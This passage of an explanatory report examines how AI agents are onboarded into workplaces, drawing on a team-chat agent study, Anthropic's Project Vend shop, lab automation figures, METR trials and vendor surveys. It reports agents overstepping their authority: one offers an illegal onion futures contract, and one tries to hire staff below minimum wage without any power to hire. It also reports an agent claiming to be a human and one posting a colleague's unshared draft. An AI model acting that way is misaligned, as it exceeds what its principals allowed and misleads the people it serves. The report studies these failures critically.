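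Team Agent started with the access that the wholesaler's agent lacks on its first morning, but it didn't understand how people used what it could open. It treated every file in a shared folder as current and authoritative, so it quoted old or speculative notes in discussions as if they were settled policy. When two versions of a document differed, it reported the difference as an error. One morning, a team of developers had to leave their own work to deal with a batch of notifications about its comments. At the wholesaler, the same habit could lead an agent to apply a price tolerance from a manual that everyone else knows is out of date.

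The users described many other broken rules:

| Unwritten rule | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Senior executives don't handle individual bugs | Tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports |
| An informal exchange of ideas needs no record | Created documents that nobody opened |
| Unfinished work stays private until its owner shares it | Posted a link to a draft poster in the team chat |
| A lively debate is not a conflict | Interrupted to suggest that two people meet |
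| Colleagues may be sarcastic | Sent someone a private message objecting to the tone of a joke |

Qadri and colleagues attribute these failures to the agent's poor grasp of tacit rules, but the causes differ. The vice-president's role is a fact about the company, and one line in an instruction file would probably have kept him or her out of the bug reports. The poster's owner, however, had just told the team how much they were looking forward to showing it to everyone, which implied that nobody had seen it yet. The agent had that message in its context but failed to draw the obvious conclusion and posted the link, which is missing ability by the definitions used for the invoices.

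Most of the rules are also not tacit in Barres and colleagues' narrow sense, since people could easily state them once the agent had broken them. It is hard to know beforehand which ones to write down. A manager preparing an agent for work is unlikely to think to mention, for example, that a debate about software design does not call for a meeting.

Some rules cannot be written down. To protect privacy, the developers kept each user's private conversations with Team Agent out of its context in the group chat. This prevented leaks but made the agent less useful. One user pointed out that a good project manager acts on things people say in confidence without repeating them, which Team Agent could not do. Another said that even engineers sometimes misjudge what to share outside the team.

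The agent helped some people a great deal, and one called it a "lifesaver". A tech lead asked it for a design document that had been lost in the chat for a month, and approved the document once the agent had found it. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a separate thread. It also traced a bug in a way that one user thought no person would have tried. The same user complained that it had filled documents with mistaken comments. Several users found that they couldn't guess from one of the agent's skills how good the others were, as people often can with a human colleague.

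### How the teams adapted

Some teams treated the agent like a new employee. One gave it only low-stakes tasks inside the team's own chat, where people could correct its mistakes before anyone else saw them. Another user compared this to how a junior colleague earns harder work by doing easy tasks well. Qadri and colleagues recommend designing the software so that a team starts with a tightly restricted agent and lets it do more as it proves reliable.

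People who corrected the agent were not always confident that it had learned anything. When one user told it to respond less often, it agreed, but the user did not know where in its memory it had stored the instruction, or whether it had stored it at all. The same user compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. An intern usually has a manager who settles conflicting instructions, but the teams had not always decided who would do this for the agent.

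Other people avoided the agent. One user soon stopped trusting it and ignored it, and some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats it couldn't read. This protected them from leaks but also removed context the agent might have needed. Another user felt obliged to watch its every action. One user described a worse effect in a chat where people ask each other for help. When the agent replied to a request, colleagues assumed the request was being handled and said nothing, even though the reply didn't help. A count of the agent's completed tasks would not include the extra supervision or the lost help from colleagues.

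The interviews can't show how common any of this was. Qadri and colleagues chose users with contrasting opinions, relied on those users' memories and did not measure changes in their work. All the teams belonged to one company whose employees like to experiment with AI. The developers had also made the agent highly proactive, partly to see how people would react, and several of its worst mistakes were interruptions that a quieter agent would not have made. A team using the same agent, set to reply only when addressed, would have been a useful comparison.

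### A shop run by an agent

The performance of an agent running a shop is easier to measure, because the shop makes or loses money. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose products, set prices and communicated with customers by chat, while the safety evaluation company Andon Labs provided the equipment and restocked the shelves. The store lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. The agent also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

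Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful phase, in which the shop expanded to New York and London and had few loss-making weeks by the end. The agent now used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained to run a shop. Anthropic gave the agent better tools, more detailed instructions and two other agents to work with.

Some of the early failures came from missing context, and these were the easiest to fix. The new inventory system always showed what the agent had paid for each item, so it no longer had to look up or remember the cost before setting a price. Customer relationship software tracked customers, suppliers and orders. The agent could also open websites to compare suppliers, create payment links so that customers paid before it ordered, and set itself reminders.

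In other cases, the information was available but the agent didn't check it. When someone requested a new product in the first phase, the agent tended to promise a low price and quick delivery without researching either. It already knew how to look up a price, but it needed an instruction to do so every time. After Anthropic told it to research both before replying, the prices and delivery times it quoted went up but became more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the most effective changes, and likens such procedures to an institution's memory of past mistakes. A company could put this kind of routine in a skill file.

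Discounts were harder to stop, because the agent gave them even when it could have known better. Anthropic put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge as chief executive, with targets for sales and profit. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, so customers got much of the money back in another form. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour's management. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many weaknesses. Clothius, an agent that designed custom clothing and other merchandise, was more useful, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job.

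### What the shopkeeper still got wrong

Several later mistakes had little to do with being new to the shop. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the January price of onions. Seymour Cash suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. If the price had risen to $0.80 in January, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The law is public, so a model has probably read about it, and a page of information about the office would not have mentioned it.

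When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone. The minimum wage is public knowledge, but somebody has to tell an agent the limits of its authority in a particular business. In a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for it, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius believed the claim and announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. A cautious newcomer could have asked to see the votes without knowing anyone in the office.

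The project shows that tools and procedures can make an agent more useful, but not how much each one contributed. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, and kept adjusting them. The customers, who were employees, also grew tired of haggling. To separate the effects, Anthropic would have had to run the new model with the old tools and instructions, or the old model with the new ones.

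Profit also doesn't reflect much of the help the agents received. Andon Labs stacked shelves and people delivered goods, which any shop without robots would need. People also rescued the agents from bad deals, and Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase because Anthropic gave it no way to pay. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a great deal of human support. Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. The idea had grown into AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

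### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

AI companies use their own agents more heavily than almost anyone, and two of them have published measurements of how much human involvement the work still needs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Under this definition, people still choose and specify the tasks. In August, high-level planning was still only a very small part of the agents' output.

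OpenAI also used an agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents by outcome and by difficulty, measured as the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

That figure isn't the agents' success rate without help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks and that people intervened in 32 of the 60. The agents completed the other 28 by themselves and might have completed some of the 32 if nobody had stepped in, so their success alone would lie between 28 and 60. An intervention could also be almost anything, such as supplying a missing file path, correcting faulty reasoning or telling the agent that the researcher had changed their mind. Only the file path would clearly count as missing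 context. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which may have been the most confused ones.

Another observation from OpenAI suggests that agents can pick up much local knowledge. Its staff report that coding agents are very good at solving problems with the company's internal research systems, which can't be learned from public text alone. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for such questions, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI presents part of this as anecdote, and improvements to the systems could also have reduced the number of questions. Still, agents there seem to sometimes provide help that a new colleague would once have asked a person for.

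### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development in which Claude reaches a given level of automation on a scale by Epoch AI. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) defines the levels and gives the results for August 2026. The table's share for the "collaborates" level alone is calculated from those results.

| Level | Who does the work | Share of work |
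|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People, with no AI or less than at AL3 | Less than 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI does everything, with no person involved | None |

The share at the "leads" level had been below 1 per cent in February, so the change was fast. But work under close human direction was still by far the largest category. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5, an AI would have to identify a problem, decide how to respond, and develop, test and deploy the solution. Claude had not reached that level in any area that Anthropic measured.

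The 26 per cent also does not measure *A*. Anthropic used internal records, such as Slack messages, to rate how much people directed the AI during each task, but much of an agent's onboarding happens before the task starts. An engineer might spend a week writing skill files and connecting an agent to the right databases, and the agent may then complete fifty tasks from short prompts. All fifty could count as AI-led, although none would have succeeded without that week's work.

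An agent that "leads" can still be checked. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined every action before it took effect, but did not help the agents with their work. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month.

### Unusually well-prepared workplaces

Both sets of numbers come from companies that sell the agents they are measuring. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators check such figures.

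METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey about use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. The same caution applies to Anthropic's earlier survey of its employees, most of whom thought they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20 per cent of their work.

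The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much more access. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers outside the company still have to take a lot on trust. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

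Even if the numbers are accurate, few other workplaces are like these. Much of the work is code and text that an agent can read, and the people using the agents can often fix the tools around them. At OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, and agents across the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. An accounts department is very unlikely to spend that much on each clerk. If people at these two companies still step in often, staff at the wholesaler would probably have to step in even more often with the same agents, at least on tasks of similar length.

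### A trial with developers who knew their code

None of these observations includes a proper comparison group. METR, which also measures agents' time horizons, ran a study with one in early 2025, although it tested people using AI tools rather than agents working alone. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, most of which would take an hour or two. For each task, they first estimated how long they would need with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI tools, such as the code editor Cursor, and compared the actual times.

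The developers had expected the tools to save time. In a later summary, METR (2026) reports that they took 19 per cent longer with the tools (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). At that rate, a task that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it. Because the study was randomised, this is much stronger evidence than the developers' own impressions, which turned out to be wrong.

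METR considered unwritten knowledge of the projects a likely reason that AI tools slowed developers down in its trial. A developer who has maintained a program for years knows why an odd piece of code is there and which changes the other maintainers will reject. The AI tool doesn't know this unless the developer explains it, and explaining it and checking the result can take longer than writing the code. This fits METR's comparison of maintainers and outside contractors, in which the maintainers were much faster. But the trial did not vary how much context the tools received, so it can't separate this explanation from others, such as errors by the models of early 2025.

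The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned for the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

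The later estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include no effect. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, and another finished none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. METR also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made people choosier.

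AI would have helped most on the missing tasks, so the true speedup is probably larger than the one in the table. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Time had also become harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy.

If the returning developers really did get faster, unwritten knowledge did not cancel out the benefit of newer tools, even for people who knew their projects well. The developers may also have become better at giving an agent the context it needed. The second trial measured how long they took with and without AI, so it cannot separate the effect of better briefing from that of better models.

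## What vendors and companies report about deployment

AI companies now sell much of the help an agent needs in a new workplace, including engineers to set it up and connections to the firm's data. Their announcements are good evidence of what this help includes but weaker evidence of how well it works, because the companies choose which results to publish.

### OpenAI Frontier

When OpenAI introduced its Frontier platform in February 2026, HP, Oracle, Uber and three other large companies were among the first customers. Frontier connects agents from OpenAI or other suppliers to a company's existing systems.

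| Part of Frontier | What it provides | What it could mean at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Business context | Shared connections to databases, customer records and internal applications | The agent can open the mailbox, the purchasing system and the scans |
| Memory | Useful information from earlier work | The agent remembers that Maria wants half a page |
| Evaluation | Measurements of how well the agent does real tasks | Maria can see how many invoices it got wrong |
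| Identity and permissions | A separate identity for each agent, with explicit limits | The agent can prepare a payment but not release it |

OpenAI calls the business context a "semantic layer", which generally means a structure that organises data from separate systems into linked objects. Such a layer could link each of the wholesaler's invoices to the matching order and delivery note. But somebody would still have to add the rule that the Danish supplier bills by the carton, because none of those systems contains it.

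The published results leave out a lot. In one of OpenAI's examples, millions of hardware tests had failed, and engineers spent thousands of hours a year looking for the causes. With agents, finding a cause took a few minutes instead of about four hours. At four hours each, a million failures would take four million hours, so the engineers must have investigated only a small fraction of them. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the agents found the right cause or how much work it took to set them up.

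At launch, only a limited set of customers could use Frontier, and OpenAI promised wider availability within months. *OpenAI Frontier*, an entry in the analyst firm Verdantix's product directory, describes Frontier as a working platform with security certifications. OpenAI has since put more emphasis on ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. Wheatley (2026) reported its July launch in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows*.

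### Claude Tag

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced a product that needs much less setup. Claude joins a company's channels in the chat program Slack, where anyone can give it a task by mentioning its name. An administrator connects it to Slack, gives it access to tools, sets a monthly spending limit and tests it in a private channel.

None of these four steps requires anyone to write down how the firm works. Claude is supposed to learn this by following the conversation in its channel and, with permission, reading other channels and data sources. Anthropic says this gives Claude the "tacit knowledge" it needs to do the best possible work.

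That claim is too strong. If the clerk once told a colleague in the channel that the Danish supplier bills by the carton, Claude could find the message and remember it. Otherwise, Claude has no more chance of knowing the rule than an agent without access to the chat. A model might also infer unwritten habits from hundreds of messages, but the agent that Qadri and colleagues studied could read its team's chat and still broke many unwritten rules.

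Administrators decide which information Claude can use in each channel, and its memories stay within the same limits. A Claude set up for sales can't pass anything on to one set up for engineering. This protects confidential information but can also keep an agent from getting information it needs. If people mention the cartons only in the warehouse channel, the Claude in the accounts channel won't have that information unless an administrator lets it read both.

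Anthropic reports that its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65 per cent of its product team's code, but it gives no comparable figure for customers. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) reports that by August staff were also using it for weekly issue reports and legal review. At that time, Claude used standing instructions as well as its memory to decide when to join a conversation, so people still had to write some of its rules.

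### How many people a deployment takes

Frontier customers also get help from forward deployed engineers, who work alongside the customer's staff. OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer* lists their duties as discovery, technical scoping, system design, building and rollout. Discovery means finding out how the customer works and what it needs, and a new employee would do much of this herself.

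Zhao's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the most specific figures. The engineers work with a customer for months to years, usually in teams of one to five. Two engineers working for six months would amount to a year of one engineer's time, not counting the time the customer's staff spend answering their questions.

Demand has been high enough for OpenAI to set up a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, in May 2026. It began by buying the consultancy Tomoro and bought a second firm, Northslope, in July. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) describes this as a bet that helping companies use AI is worth more than improving the models. Anthropic has made a similar investment, forming a company called Ode with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

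| Group | People | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal group | More than 100 | – |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | About 200 (Tomoro brought about 150) | $4 billion |
| Ode | About 160 | Part of a $1.5 billion joint venture |

According to Zhao, the figure for the internal group is the size of the team Arnaud Fournier led at OpenAI before he became the Deployment Company's chief technology officer. The figure of 200 comes from the newsletter Engineering Leadership, which interviewed Colin Jarvis, who now heads the internal group. Jarvis said OpenAI wanted to keep that group relatively small and continue expanding the Deployment Company.

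These engineers can help only a small share of companies. OpenAI says it has experience with more than a million businesses. If it had 500 engineers and sent one to each customer, it could help 0.05 per cent of those businesses at a time. The rest have to rely on their own staff or outside consultants, and OpenAI is spending $150 million on a network of consulting partners.

One such partner, Thinking Machines, describes a case like the wholesaler's. It claims in Daily Tribune's *AI agents emerge as next frontiers of enterprise tech in PHL* (2026) that an agent made a supplier process, from purchase order to payment, 32 times faster. The agent reads invoices and shipping documents, some in Chinese, and sends suppliers reminders that employees used to send. But much of the gain could come from sending reminders promptly, which requires little knowledge of the customer's business. The claim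 also doesn't cover how many invoices the agent handled correctly or how long it took people to set its limits.

### Whether model intelligence is the obstacle

In its Frontier announcement, OpenAI argued that companies are slowed down by how they build and run agents, not by "model intelligence." It had an interest in saying so, since it was launching a product to fix the problem. Still, OpenAI and its investors would have little reason to spend billions of dollars on engineers if agents could already work out how a company operates without help.

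The need for engineers doesn't prove the whole claim, though. Companies also hire consultants to install ordinary accounting software, and much of that work is connecting systems and setting permissions. An agent needs the same connections however intelligent its model is. A better agent might do other parts of the job itself, such as reading files and asking people to find out how a department works. When engineers do this work, they are making up for a limitation of the agent as well as organising the company's information.

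The two were hard to separate at the Spanish bank BBVA. Its staff had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk. According to Zhao, an OpenAI engineer then helped them redesign it, partly by adding agents to check other agents' work. Accuracy rose from below 60 per cent to 80 per cent.

BBVA's staff already knew the bank, so missing information about the workplace probably wasn't the main problem. The engineer's improvements to the scaffolding support OpenAI's point about how companies build agents, but they reduced missing ability (*P* − *C*) rather than missing context (*C* − *A*). The tool was still wrong one time in five, and a better model might have corrected some of those errors. BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so its account isn't independent.

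OpenAI's other argument, in its August 2026 report *Enterprise signals*, is that all its business customers have access to the same models, so something else must explain why some use AI much more than the rest. But the customers' work also differs. A software company may use agents heavily because current models are good at programming, while a construction company may use them less because the models are bad at much of what it does. A better model could still increase use at the construction company.

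The same report attributes the spread of agents into office work partly to better models. It says progress was slower there than in programming because many office tasks come with limited context, are hard to specify and have no clear test of success. OpenAI expects larger models and better training to let agents do more of this work. When Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own work, they fell short of the employee standard, which also suggests that model intelligence still matters. OpenAI's claim is therefore most plausible for tasks that agents already do well once someone has supplied the context.

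OpenAI has also changed its account of how much customers must do. At Frontier's launch, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told reporters that companies needed a simple way to use agents "without the need to rework everything", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents*. In August, Mark Jeffrey, who runs OpenAI's partnerships in Southeast Asia and Taiwan, said that companies had to redesign their processes rather than add AI to the existing ones, the Daily Tribune reported. Dresser may have meant only that companies could keep their software, but redesigning how people work is a much larger job than connecting a database.

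### What a survey of companies shows

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. The survey had 1,719 respondents from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. McKinsey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, and asked respondents how far their organisations had got with them in each business function.

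Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent of respondents reported scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Across all respondents, IT was the most common function, with 12 per cent reporting that they were scaling agents there.

In the same survey, 37 per cent of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same share as in 2025. That figure covers every kind of AI at organisations of all sizes, while the 40 per cent covers agents at large organisations, so the two figures don't establish whether the companies that scaled agents earned more.

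A useful agent may also have too small an effect for anyone to notice. Suppose the accounts department makes up 3 per cent of the wholesaler's costs and the agent saves a tenth of that. Total costs would fall by 0.3 per cent, and a change in the price of steel might affect them more than that.

Of the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own jobs and gave their level, 72 per cent were top executives or senior managers, and only 13 per cent had no managerial role. An executive may know that the firm has bought an agent for accounts, but is less likely to know how many hours the clerk spends explaining the work to it.

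Companies that benefit most from AI seem to prepare for it differently. Tinkoff and colleagues call respondents "high performers" if they attribute at least 5 per cent of earnings to AI and describe its value as significant. Only 92 respondents qualified. Nearly three quarters of them reported fundamental changes to workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. They were also more likely to have arrangements such as a semantic layer for company data. This fits the view that context matters, but high performers also spend more on AI and have more committed leaders, so the survey can't show which of these factors made the difference.

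Obstacles other than missing context could also keep an organisation from scaling agents or profiting from them. About one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their use of AI, and about one in ten said this of agents. A bank might keep an agent away from payments because of the law or the risk of a large loss, even if the agent had been given every rule. A firm with 20 invoices a month has little reason to install an agent. To isolate the effect of missing context, researchers would have to survey organisations about why projects failed despite having enough money, legal approval and demand.

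### What token counts show

OpenAI uses customers' usage records instead of their opinions. Each month it ranks business customers by output tokens per active user, a measure of how much text and code the models generate for each person. It compares the top 10 per cent, which it calls "frontier firms" (unrelated to the Frontier platform), with "typical firms" between the 45th and 55th percentiles. In June 2026 frontier firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

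Some gap is inevitable because OpenAI sorts the firms by the same measure it then compares. The growth since January is more informative, though it may mostly reflect the spread of agents, which generate far more text than a chatbot does. By June, OpenAI's coding agent Codex accounted for 64 per cent of the output tokens that Codex and ChatGPT generated for business customers. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals*, found that the number of messages explained only 36 per cent of a 3.5-fold gap.

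The heaviest users also give their agents more help:

| Share of weekly active users who use | Frontier firms | Typical firms |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 19% | 3% |
| Plugins (which can combine skills with access to company data and tools) | 21% | 9% |

The experiments with skill files found that a skill can make an agent more useful, so people may give an agent more work once it has one. But people who already use agents all day also have more reason to install skills and plugins. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* claims only that the wider gap "appears alongside" greater use of these features.

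OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one. They are an even worse measure of onboarding, because missing context can increase the count. An agent that doesn't know the delivery notes are in the "Henrik" folder may search dozens of folders and write about each one, using more tokens and taking longer than an agent that knows the location. Cost, law and demand also affect token counts, as they affect the survey answers.

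### Treating agents as employees

Fuller argues that companies are missing out on AI's value because they haven't reorganised work around it. He recommends setting clear roles, evaluating regularly, introducing agents gradually, and keeping people responsible for oversight and risk. He expects this to reduce confusion and make agents more acceptable to staff.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to test what happens when a company calls an agent an employee. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, they surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31 per cent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their organisation listed agents on a chart of its staff or workflows. Wiles is at Boston University, and her co-authors work for Boston Consulting Group.

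Wiles and colleagues asked managers to review five documents with deliberate errors. Managers in human resources reviewed job descriptions, and those in finance reviewed budgets. The researchers randomly told managers that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Dunham (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that managers had 20 minutes and that the AI employee was called ALEX-3 and the human Alex. The documents were identical, so only the label could cause systematic differences between the groups.

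The label had no statistically significant effect across all managers, but it did have an effect among those whose organisations already listed agents on a chart. The percentages in this table are derived from the changes Wiles and colleagues report for that group.

| Managers with agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | About 44% | About 37% |
| Requests for additional review | About 50% | About 72% |

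When the AI was labeled an "AI employee", these managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. They seem to have passed the checking to someone else rather than trusted the work more. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) mentions a workplace where colleagues casually blamed mistakes on an AI system called Kevin.

The result needs to be replicated. It comes from a preliminary draft and depends on a group of about 290 managers, or fewer than 100 per label if the groups were equal. Organisations that list agents on a chart are also larger and more often in technology or finance, so their managers may react to the label because of the chart or because of something else about those workplaces.

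If the effect is real, it could make onboarding harder. Wiles and colleagues describe an imaginary accounts payable agent, "Heath Ledger", which matches invoices to orders but needs a manager's approval to release a payment. The agent depends on its manager to catch its mistakes. If she misses more of them because she sees them as the agent's responsibility, the firm pays more wrong invoices and the agent gets fewer corrections to learn from. The experiment covered a single round of review, so it did not test this longer-term effect.

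The experiment doesn't contradict most of Fuller's advice, because it changed a name and a job status, not the clarity of the agent's role or how often anyone evaluated it. According to Dunham, Wiles also recommends that a named person own every agent and answer for its mistakes, which is close to Fuller's call for explicit accountability. Maria could give the agent a written role and review its work every month without calling it a colleague, and she would still answer for the payments.
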